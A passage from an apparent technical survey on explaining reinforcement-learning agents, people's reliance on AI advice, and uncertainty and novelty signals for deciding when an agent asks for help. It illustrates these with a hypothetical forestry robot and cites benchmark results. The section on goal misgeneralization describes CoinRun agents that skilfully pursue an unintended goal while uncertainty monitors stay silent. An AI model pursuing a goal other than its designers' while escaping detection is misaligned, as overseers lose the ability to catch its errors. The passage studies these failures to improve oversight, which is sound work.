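Eight experienced strategy game players rated Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs on a scale from 1 to 5. The graphs of single moments averaged 4.63 for helping people understand the agent, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for containing enough information. The trust ratings averaged 4.38 for confidence that the agent would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate its moves and 4.75 for consistency with its strategy.

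With eight people, one person changing one answer by one point moves the average by 0.125, which is the difference between 4.38 and 4.50. Zhang and colleagues also report no matching ratings for the alternative display, which showed Shapley-type scores for each feature, so there is nothing to compare the 4.63 with. An experimenter on the call also explained a graph to one player who had found it confusing, and an operator on a hillside would not have that help.

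In a prediction test that was part of Zhang and colleagues' study, the players answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the graphs and 4 of 8 without them. If the graphs made no difference and the answers were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The researchers call the evidence exploratory and say they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons.

A small group is much better at finding problems. If a flaw in a display confuses one user in three, the chance that at least one of eight people will run into it is

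$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{8}\approx 96\%$$

Zhang and colleagues' players found two such flaws. One player mistook a pair of arrows running in opposite directions between two types of unit for a contradiction, when the arrows represented a trade-off in what to build. The same player noted that the overall graph didn't show direction or strength. Eight foresters could find flaws like these in the robot's display in an afternoon, but the manufacturer couldn't learn from their ratings how often they would send the robot up the wrong track.

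### From understanding to decisions

Better understanding doesn't always lead to better decisions. After the first task, Huber and colleagues asked the same participants which of two Pac-Man agents they would choose to play for them, once to score the most points and once to survive the longest. This choice is a closer measure of reliance than a trust rating, because it can be checked against each agent's record. Participants who saw the new images had identified the agents' strategies about twice as well as those who saw no images, but they did not make better choices.

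Huber and colleagues' explanation is that people also need to know the game. Many assume that an agent that lives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can win by eating blue ghosts, which are worth a lot of points. Similarly, an operator can learn from a display that the robot prioritizes saving time over reducing wear, but she still has to know whether the slope she is working on that day will hold the robot. In this respect, a forester with years of experience on that soil is better placed than the people in the study.

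The images didn't make participants more satisfied either. Those who saw no images rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from those who saw images from the earlier method. For the new images, Huber and colleagues tested only whether satisfaction was higher than without images. The p-value was 0.996, so the group that saw the new images and understood the agents best was probably less satisfied than the group that saw no images and understood them least. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

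In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied people who received advice and then decided for themselves. Their 28 participants played a taxi driver in a simulated city, and an agent advised them where to drive next. Each person played 12 steps with ADESSE's explanations and 12 with a set of five saliency maps made with LIME, a common method for explaining the output of any model. ADESSE's explanations combined a map of supply and demand, arrows showing what the agent would advise from every square, and a short list of the factors behind its forecast.

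People rated ADESSE higher on every question, including whether it showed how reliable and trustworthy the agent was, and took about 27% less time to choose with it. They also earned more, 98.2 compared with 90.2. The paper's summary describes the increase in earnings as significant, but the p-value of 0.08 is above the 0.05 threshold that Schleibaum and colleagues set.

Every participant in the study received explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than advice alone. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often participants followed the agent, but their main results cover only ratings, time and reward. The share of advice followed would not be enough to judge reliance. The higher earnings could mean that participants followed good advice more often, rejected bad advice more often, or followed more advice of any quality from an agent that played better than they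 did. To distinguish these, the researchers would have to count how often participants followed good advice and bad advice separately.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have made that distinction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct, as in the invented table of 100 forks.

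*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Neither explanations from the system nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

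Neither result comes from agents that act over time, and a meta-analysis averages over good and bad designs. An explanation of a route might expose errors that an explanation of a single classification can't. Still, the studies of reinforcement learning agents give no reason to expect different results from their explanations. Towers and colleagues' participants were often confident and wrong, which could plausibly lead people to accept bad advice.

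One response is to show uncertainty next to the recommendation. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score helped people trust a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but the joint decisions didn't become more accurate. They suggest that accuracy depends on whether people have knowledge that can make up for the model's errors. The forester has such knowledge about soil. But a score can direct her attention only if it is low where the robot is likely to be wrong, and a robot that reports 90% confidence on wet clay would make her less likely to catch its mistakes there.

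Another reply is that explanations fail when people can't easily check them. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. The researchers found that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier, people followed wrong advice less often.

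This suggests that the robot should display explanations its operator can check. She can't check an expected tipping penalty of −2.0, but she can check "maximum tilt 20 degrees, ground firm" by looking at the slope or pushing a stick into it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) also calls for explanations to include where a model's data came from and how good the model is. A line such as "2 of 4,000 training slopes were wet" would help her decide whether to follow the robot in the rain more than a detailed account of its preference for speed would.

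Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested displays meant to do this, such as one that asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. These displays reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a manufacturer guided by satisfaction scores would have dropped the most effective ones. With this approach, the robot would stop at a fork until the operator had picked a track. That is reasonable at a few dangerous places but impossible for 36,000 decisions an hour.

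## How an agent estimates its own uncertainty

Engineers calculate an uncertainty signal and have the robot ask for help when the signal passes a threshold. They can't use an action value, such as the 6.0 for the steep track, because it doesn't measure confidence. They can calculate the signal from the agent's action probabilities, from disagreement among several value estimates, from the predicted spread of the return, or from how unfamiliar the state is. At the same fork, one of these signals can be high while another is close to zero.

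### The spread of the action probabilities

Many policies give each action a probability. The cheapest signal is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread:

$$H(s)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of an agent's action probabilities is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, if all *n* actions are equally likely. A simpler measure is the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities. Both use probabilities the network has already produced, so they need only a little arithmetic and no extra training.

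At the fork, the softmax function turns the robot's values of 6.0, 5.0 and 0 into probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. The entropy is 0.59, out of a maximum of 1.10, and the margin is 0.46. At the junction on level ground, where the two tracks are worth 8.0 and 7.9, the entropy is 0.69 and the margin is only 0.05. The junction is more uncertain by both measures, although if the values are right, taking the wrong track there would reduce the robot's expected return by only 0.1. Both measures also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubled every reward, the entropy at the fork would fall to 0.37, even though the robot would know no more than before.

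The problem is clearer with an agent that calls a fair coin, receiving 1 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one. After a million flips, it calls heads and tails with 50% probability each, so its entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two actions. But it has learned everything it can about the coin, and no expert could improve its calls. Another agent that has seen only two flips, both heads, might call heads with 95% probability. Its entropy is 0.20, even though it knows almost nothing about the coin.

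Some robot policies produce each movement as a series of small units called tokens, each with its own probabilities. For these policies, *INSIGHT* (2025) calculates several uncertainty measures for every token and trains a second network to predict from them whether the robot needs help. This avoids picking an entropy threshold by hand, but someone has to label examples of when the robot needed help.

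### Disagreement among value estimates

Another way to find out what an agent hasn't learned is to train several value networks and compare them. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The networks end up with similar value estimates where the agent has plenty of experience, but their estimates differ where it has little.

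Suppose the robot has five such networks:

| | Five estimates | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep track | 9, 8, 2, 10, 1 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Flat track | 5.2, 5.0, 4.9, 5.1, 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The 6.0 on the display is now the average of five networks' estimates for the steep track, none of which is close to 6.0. Three networks rate the steep track well above the flat one, and two rate it well below. The standard deviation of the estimates (the square root of the variance) is about 3.7, nearly four times the steep track's lead of 1.0. But the policy compares only the means, so the robot takes the steep track even though that option has the most uncertain estimate.

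Five separate networks take about five times the memory and computation of one. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reduce this cost in a method called Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). They use one network whose last layer splits into several heads. The heads share the earlier layers, but each makes its own estimate of every action value and can learn from its own random selection of the recorded steps. The signal for a state is the variance across the heads, averaged over the actions:

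$$\mu(s)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\operatorname{Var}_i\bigl[Q_i(s,a)\bigr]$$

In a small grid world, this uncertainty estimate started high and fell as the agent trained, regardless of the number of heads. With two heads, it sometimes jumped when the agent encountered something new, while with 100 it followed a smooth curve. Da Silva and colleagues chose five heads for their main experiments because each head adds weights to train.

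Averaging over actions hides which action is in doubt. For the two tracks alone, the robot's signal is (14 + 0.02) / 2 = 7.01. If waiting is also an option and all the heads estimate its value at 0, the signal drops to 4.67. With a threshold of 5, the robot would call the forester in the first case and carry on uphill in the second. The variance also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling them would raise the 14 to 56. RCMP's thresholds of 0.11 and 0.1, chosen for tasks with rewards of 1 and −1, would be useless for the robot. Its designer might do better to count the heads that rate a different track highest, which is two out of five here and doesn't change with the scale.

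Monte Carlo dropout gets varied estimates from a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. To estimate uncertainty, engineers leave dropout on after training, run the same state through the network many times and measure how much the output varies. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) warns that dropout inside a reinforcement learning agent can harm its learning, which is already noisy. The paper's method instead trains a second network with dropout on the same examples and uses no dropout in the agent's own network. It uses 100 passes per state, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second would need 1,000 passes a second.

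Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, apply dropout to a policy that outputs probabilities, also with 100 passes, and use the results to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. With *p* for the probabilities from pass *i* out of *N*, and a bar for their average over all passes,

$$U_e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a)\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)},\qquad U_a=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a)\ln p_i(a)$$

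The epistemic part measures how much the passes disagree. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual passes. If half the passes are certain of the steep track and half are certain of the flat one, the epistemic part is 0.69 and the aleatoric part is 0. If every pass gives each track 50%, as with the fair coin, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.69.

An agent needs this distinction before it takes up an expert's time. But the system in *When to ASK* consults a language model when the sum of the two parts passes a threshold, and the sum is 0.69 in both cases. The sum always equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so the rule doesn't use how much the 100 passes disagreed. Monteiro and colleagues argue that a language model's common sense can also help when an observation is ambiguous, such as when several paths are valid. That is reasonable if the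 language model can find a reason to prefer one path, but the language model can't help with the coin. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses only the epistemic part, because the aleatoric part is irreducible.

### The predicted spread of the return

An agent can also learn how much its results vary. In Singi, He and colleagues (2023), *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, the robot asks for help where the return could turn out very differently from one attempt to the next. Alongside the ordinary action value *Q*, it learns *M*, the average of the squared return. The variance of the return is then

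$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=M(s,a)-Q(s,a)^2$$

The agent updates *M* after each step in the same way as *Q*, by moving it towards a target:

$$M(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,M(s,a)+\alpha\left[r^2+2\gamma\,r\,Q(s',a')+\gamma^2M(s',a')\right]$$

where *a′* is the action with the highest value in the next state. The bracket comes from squaring the reward plus the discounted return that follows. (The paper's own version omits the *r* from the middle term, but the square requires it.) The method costs one extra estimator during training and one extra calculation per decision.

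This signal indicates whether the robot's −2.0 for tipping reflects a 10% chance of losing 20 or a 2% chance of losing 100, which the reward table does not show. Ignoring other sources of chance, the variance of the return is 36 in the first case and 196 in the second.

Like entropy, though, the variance is a flawed measure of ignorance, because it can stay high even when the agent has little left to learn. Each call of the fair coin returns 1 or −1, so *Q* is 0, *M* is 1 and the variance is 1, no matter how many flips the agent has seen. Five value networks trained on a million flips would all give estimates close to 0, so they would barely disagree. Similarly, a robot that knew from long experience that exactly one climb in ten ends in a fall would still have a variance of 36.

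When the spread in an agent's possible outcomes comes from chance, whether asking for help is worthwhile depends on what the expert can do. Singi and colleagues tested their method in a "slippery" grid world, where the agent moved in its chosen direction with a probability of only 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. The agent couldn't avoid this randomness, but the expert's moves never slipped, so calling the expert removed the spread. An expert who could only give directions would not have removed it, because the agent would still have slipped. In another test, the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and some places looked identical. The spread there came from missing information, which the expert could supply because they saw the whole map.

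The learned variances were compared with variances measured by running the policy many times. In a grid with traps, eight of the ten states with the highest learned variance were also in the measured top ten, and four of the top five were in the measured top five. The matches were six of ten and one of five in a grid with a risky shortcut, and seven of ten and four of five in the grid with a limited view. If the agent in the shortcut grid could make only a few requests for help, it would therefore have made most of them in the wrong states.

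An agent can also measure both kinds of uncertainty at once. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several heads that each predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. The spread within each distribution reflects chance, and the differences between distributions reflect lack of knowledge. After a million flips, every head would predict the same two outcomes for the coin, so only the uncertainty due to chance would be high. One version of the method compares only the heads' estimates of the worst outcomes, which would suit a robot whose main danger is a rare fall.

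### Ensembles, dropout and variance networks compared

Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, compared three signals on the same tasks: an ensemble, dropout, and a variance network, which had not been used for this purpose before. A variance network has two outputs for each action, an estimate μ of the value and an estimate σ² of how widely the training targets scatter around it. With *y* for the target, it learns by minimizing the average of

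$$(y-\mu)^2+\lambda\left[\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2\right]$$

A larger σ² makes a given error count for less, but the logarithm adds a penalty that keeps the network from raising σ² everywhere. The weight λ balances the bracketed term against the ordinary squared error. Using one network takes less compute than using an ensemble, and in principle the network measures uncertainty due to chance.

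The agents were learning four simulated control tasks and could ask a trained teacher for up to 2,000 actions. Each result in the table is the sum of the scores from regular tests during training, averaged over 15 runs, and higher is better. The settings of each method were tuned separately.

| Task | No advice | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 1,166 | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 |
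| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −15,176 | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car (rock a car out of a valley) | −11,712 | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 |

The variance network performed significantly better than the ensemble on the first two tasks and about the same on the others. Dropout performed worst on every task, though on Lunar Lander the standard errors, between 517 and 950, are far larger than the differences between the methods. The ranking on Lunar Lander also depended on the rule for requesting advice. When Nuttall replaced the fixed threshold with one that adapted to the agent's recent uncertainty and rewards, the variance network scored 3,227, while the ensemble scored 934, lower than the score without advice.

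The pole and the arm move by fixed physical rules, so little of the scatter in their targets can have come from chance in the environment. Much of it probably came from the agent's behavior and value estimates, which were still changing. If so, the variance network was partly measuring how much the agent had left to learn, and it might not do so for a robot with a frozen policy. The results therefore don't show that chance is the best reason to ask for help.

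The three signals also led the agents to ask at very different times. By episode 30 on Cartpole, the dropout agent had used all 2,000 requests, the variance-network agent 262 and the ensemble agent about one, even though all three were beginners. The dropout signal kept rising after its agent had mastered the task. On Mountain Car, the variance-network agent had used all its requests by episode 150, when the ensemble agent had used 174. An engineer can't reuse one signal's threshold for another, or assume that a signal that triggers few requests on one task will do the same on the next.

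Nuttall also tested calibration by checking whether, for example, a 90% interval around an estimate contained the true value 90% of the time. On a simple line-fitting problem, the variance network was almost perfect, with a calibration error of 0.003, compared with 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble. Nuttall checked calibration on action values by running each agent 100 times from the start state. None of the three methods was well calibrated, and they mostly understated the uncertainty. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble had a smaller error than the variance network, 1.11 compared with 5.66. Success on the line-fitting problem, where the random noise was exactly the kind a variance network is built to learn, was therefore little guide to calibration on action values.

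If the robot's ensemble understates uncertainty in the same way, the designer shouldn't treat the standard deviation of 3.7 as a literal margin of error. The variance can still help rank situations, since the forester should probably look at a fork with a variance of 14 before one with a variance of 0.02.

### Novelty

The last group of signals measures how much a state differs from the training data, without using values or actions. The simplest one counts how often the agent has visited the state. This works in a small grid, but a forestry robot's camera will hardly ever produce the same image twice, so the robot needs a measure that treats images similar to earlier ones as familiar.

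Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheap one. They create a target network *f* with random weights and never change it. Its outputs mean nothing, but it always gives the same output for the same input. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those outputs on the states the agent meets in training. The novelty of a state is the predictor's error:

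$$e(s)=\bigl\|\hat f(s)-f(s)\bigr\|^2$$

The predictor's error should be small for states like those in training and larger for others. One test of this used predictors trained on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more examples of the other digit a predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

Earlier methods had the agent predict its next observation and treated errors as a sign of novelty. This fails when the observation depends on chance, as with a coin flip, because the agent can never learn to predict the result and the situation always looks new. Burda and colleagues call this the "noisy-TV" problem, after an imaginary agent that can't leave a television showing static. In random network distillation, the answer being predicted doesn't depend on chance, so errors should come mainly from a lack of similar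 examples, although imperfect training of the predictor can also cause them.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" used a predictor network's error as a reward for exploring, which sent agents towards unfamiliar rooms in video games. A deployed robot would treat a high error as a reason for caution. Its engineers would have to freeze the predictor along with the policy. If the predictor kept learning, its error on a wet slope would fall after enough climbs, and the slope would stop counting as new even though the frozen policy had learned nothing from them.

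Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect novelty to disagreement in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They prove that for infinitely wide networks of the same design, the expected error of random network distillation equals the variance of an ensemble. In that idealized case, the variance depends only on which inputs were in the training data, not on the rewards or values attached to them. This gives engineers some reason to use two networks instead of many, but the proof doesn't establish how closely the two signals agree for the finite networks on a robot's onboard computer. The usual novelty score also gives the operator only one number for the whole fork, while the ensemble shows that the doubt concerns the steep track.

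Other methods measure familiarity from a network's internal representation of the state. Deep SVDD, a general method for detecting anomalies, trains a network φ to map the training states close to a fixed point *c*, and scores a new state by its squared distance from *c*, ‖φ(*s*) − *c*‖². Engineers have to restrict the network's design, because otherwise it could map every state to *c* and score them all as familiar. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) takes the representation from a robot policy that is already trained and checks how well the training data cover the current situation. This requires no retraining and leaves the robot's actions unchanged, so it is useful for large models, where even a small ensemble takes a lot of computation.

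All of these score one state at a time. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, look at the last ten time steps instead. For each sensor, their detector calculates two statistics. One is the mean of the ten readings, which reveals a lasting shift. The other compares the latest reading with the earlier ones in the window:

$$k=s\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i}(x_{\text{last}}-x_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

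Here *s* and σ control the scale and sensitivity. With *s* = 1.5, the paper's value, a tilt sensor that reads 5 degrees ten times in a row gives *k* = 1.5. If the last reading jumps to 8 degrees, the sum is 9 × 3² = 81, and with σ² also set to 81, *k* falls to 0.55. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, is trained on normal data and turns each sensor's two statistics into a score. The final signal is the average of these scores over the sensors.

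DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, a similar detector that calculates 794 statistics per window, and 4 minutes for PEDM, an ensemble that predicts the next state and measures its error. Aljaafari and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability that a detector scores an abnormal moment higher than a normal one, so guessing would get 0.5. When they added noise to an agent's observations, DEEDEE scored between 0.77 and 0.96. By their figures, it beat PEDM in 11 of these 12 tests and lost the other 0.82 to 0.87, although they write that it won all 12. When noise altered the environment's response instead, DEEDEE won all 12 tests.

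The order reversed for some abrupt physical changes. On a simulated robot arm with severe noise in its actions, PEDM scored 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65. DEEDEE led by 0.76 to 0.50 on another arm, whose actions the researchers rescaled severely. A manufacturer would have to know which changes its robots are likely to meet before choosing between PEDM and DEEDEE.

Timing also limits any detector that depends on recent readings. At ten readings a second, DEEDEE's window covers one second. It might detect the first slip on wet clay almost at once, but at the fork the robot is still on firm ground and its last ten readings are normal. The ensemble's five estimates already disagree at the fork, before the robot turns uphill.

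## Why agents misjudge what they do not know

At the fork, the ensemble's five networks gave different estimates because each had filled a gap in its experience differently. If they had all filled it the same way and rated the steep track at 9, the variance would have been 0 and no alarm would have sounded, however wet the slope. An uncertainty signal helps only if it rises where the agent is likely to fail, and several separate causes can keep it low there.

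### What training leaves out

After each step in training, an agent corrects its estimates using the reward it received. The correction does not depend on whether the agent could have known that it was about to do badly. Suppose every training track is dry and two versions of the robot drive identically on all of them, but on wet clay only the first version's entropy would rise. Both versions collect the same rewards in training, so training does not favor the first. Which version the manufacturer gets depends on chance and the design of the network.

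Training also does not push a network to keep information that never affected its reward. In training on dry tracks, the robot's network could learn to ignore the shine of wet ground without losing reward. A signal calculated from its later layers would then miss the wet ground, because earlier layers would have discarded the information.

Engineers can add uncertainty estimates with methods such as ensembles or dropout, but Nuttall's calibration tests showed that these estimates aren't necessarily accurate.

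### Networks that are wrong together

A network produces an output for every input, and it can be confident even when the input is far from its training data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, recall that early research on unfamiliar inputs found such confident outputs in neural classifiers. Value networks can make a similar mistake by extending a pattern too far. Suppose the robot trained on slopes from 5 to 15 degrees, where the value of a short, steep track fell from 9.6 to 9.2. A network that continues this trend will rate a 20-degree slope at 9.0. If the robot usually tips over on wet clay at that angle, the true value might be 2.

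Networks that have the same design and learned from overlapping samples of the same trips may well continue the trend in the same way. To see why an ensemble can't reveal this, write each network's estimate as the true value plus an error *b* that all the networks share and an error ε that belongs to network *i* alone:

$$Q_i(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+b(s,a)+\varepsilon_i(s,a),\qquad \operatorname{Var}_i\bigl[Q_i(s,a)\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}_i\bigl[\varepsilon_i(s,a)\bigr]$$

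The shared error does not affect the variance. If the shared error *b* is 7 and the individual errors are all 0, every estimate is 9, the average is wrong by 7 and the variance is 0. Five hundred networks with the same shared error would do no better than five.

A shared error can also arise in a state that the agent knows well. If one of the robot's front wheels has seized, networks trained on a working robot will all make the same wrong prediction, that it turns left on command. The proof by Zanger and colleagues implies the same for idealized networks, whose variance can't reflect a change in what follows an action.

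*OOD-RL-Bench* offers some indirect evidence. One of its detectors measured how much an ensemble's predictions of the next state disagreed. Another, PEDM, measured how far such predictions were from the actual next state. On the scale used for DEEDEE's results, where guessing would score 0.5, PEDM averaged 0.874 over nine kinds of disturbance and the disagreement detector averaged 0.720.

In a follow-up on six simulated tasks, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found that even a single network's prediction error beat ensemble disagreement, by 0.911 to 0.864. This would be expected if the members of an ensemble often made the same mistake, but neither study reports how often they did. PEDM, like DEEDEE, still couldn't warn the robot until it had started up the slope.

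### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that just went right earned as much as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

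The forestry robot would have the same problem if the stand of trees had always been uphill in training. If it were then sent to a stand in the valley, it would still climb the steep track without slipping. The fork would look like hundreds it had already seen, so a novelty signal would stay low. Five value networks trained on the same trips would probably all favor the climb, so their disagreement would stay low too.

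Value estimates did not help in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

The policy and the value estimates had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, although the estimated value was highest just before the wall. An operator watching for falling values would have received a warning only after the agent had passed the place where the coin used to be.

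Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's performance when the coin could be anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position over the last 20% of the level was enough. This remedy depends on designers knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Few designers would have thought to check whether their agent was following color or shape.

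An agent could also work out the right goal later. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels without rewards. A robot with a frozen policy cannot do this, so it has to get help from someone else.

### Asking after the mistake

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask an expert for help in time. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its uncertainty signal passed a threshold, the expert chose its next action.

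They first tried five signals based on the agent's action probabilities, including entropy and the probability of the most likely action. To set the thresholds, they recorded each signal on the original levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest action probability makes the agent ask for help whenever that probability is lower than it was in 80% of training situations. All five signals improved the agent's results, even when it asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly.

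But the agent asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, and mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. The forestry robot would likewise pass the turning to the valley without asking, then call the forester from the top of the hill because there were no trees, provided it had not tipped over on the climb.

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, the detector that scores a state by its distance from a central point. It did only slightly better than the action probabilities when applied to the game's images, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, but its requests for help had no connection with the coin.

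An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the five action-based signals and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread throughout the level. If an agent takes 20 steps to reach the coin and has a 10% chance of asking at each step, the chance that it asks at least once in time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An agent that becomes uncertain only at the wall never asks in time. A signal that reliably triggers requests at the wrong moments can therefore do worse than asking at random.

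To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two request rules directly on the levels with randomly placed coins. A manufacturer usually couldn't do this, because it would need data from the deployment environment in advance. Both rules did far better than all the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone.

The rule given the game's images triggered a request for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the first agent's internal features triggered one 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second rule had learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, so no signal calculated from them could have responded to the coin.

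This conclusion fits the finding that the value estimates didn't change when a coin came into view, but the evidence for it is indirect. The features might contain some trace of the coin that the request rule didn't use. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. The experiments also cover only one game and one training method, and the agent receives no penalty for requests. Still, the result gives an engineer a good reason to run the robot's novelty detector on the camera image as well as on the policy's features.

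### Changes that hardly show

Some changes barely show in any single reading, unlike the misplaced coin, which was visible on the screen. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures how much this affects detection. Mittag and colleagues trained one agent to land the simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander and froze its policy. Eight detectors learned what normal flight looks like from 30 undisturbed episodes. The researchers then disturbed 20 episodes in each of nine ways, starting a third of the way through each episode. The table gives the best score any detector achieved, with an invented equivalent for the robot.

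| Disturbance | Equivalent for the robot | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | A failing tilt sensor | 0.999 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Software that mixes up its records | 0.999 |
| Some readings drop to zero | A loose cable | 0.998 |
| All readings shift suddenly | Sensors knocked out of alignment | 0.997 |
| All movements larger than normal | Ice on the track | 0.927 |
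| A control sticks | Jammed steering | 0.919 |
| Movements grow gradually larger | Wearing brakes | 0.869 |
| Readings arrive late | A slow camera link | 0.697 |
| Movements change for one action only | A motor that surges in one gear | 0.636 |

Faulty readings were easy to detect because they look wrong on their own or don't fit the readings around them. Delayed readings were harder to detect because each one was correct a moment earlier. At ten readings a second, a delay of ten steps means the robot sees the track as it was one second earlier. If it is driving at 2 meters per second, each image looks normal but was taken 2 meters back. To catch 95% of the delayed moments, the best detector would also have to flag about 85% of the normal ones.

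The benchmark may make delays look harder to detect than they are in practice. The researchers added the delay to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never acted on the old readings. A robot that steered by old images would probably start to weave, and a detector might notice the weaving.

A change that affects only one action is also hard to find because the robot behaves normally until it uses the faulty gear, so most readings contain no evidence of the fault. Small changes are hard to find as well. For the disturbance that made all movements larger, PEDM's score fell from 0.927 to 0.608 as the researchers reduced the disturbance's strength from 0.8 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

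A detector with a high score can still raise its alarm late. PEDM had the best average score, but on average it took 272 of the 334 steps remaining in the episode to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal step in a set of test flights, so even clearly abnormal steps often stayed below it. A detector that used simple statistics over a window of readings took 49 steps on average, and its average score was only slightly lower, at 0.839.

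The choice of normal examples can also make a useless detector look good. In Lunar Lander, many detectors' scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a test compares the disturbed end of an episode with its undisturbed beginning, this rise is mistaken for detection of the disturbance. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed episode. The result for one detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, then fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

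These results come from one agent in one simulated task, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a ranking of detectors.

### A detector that checks each transition

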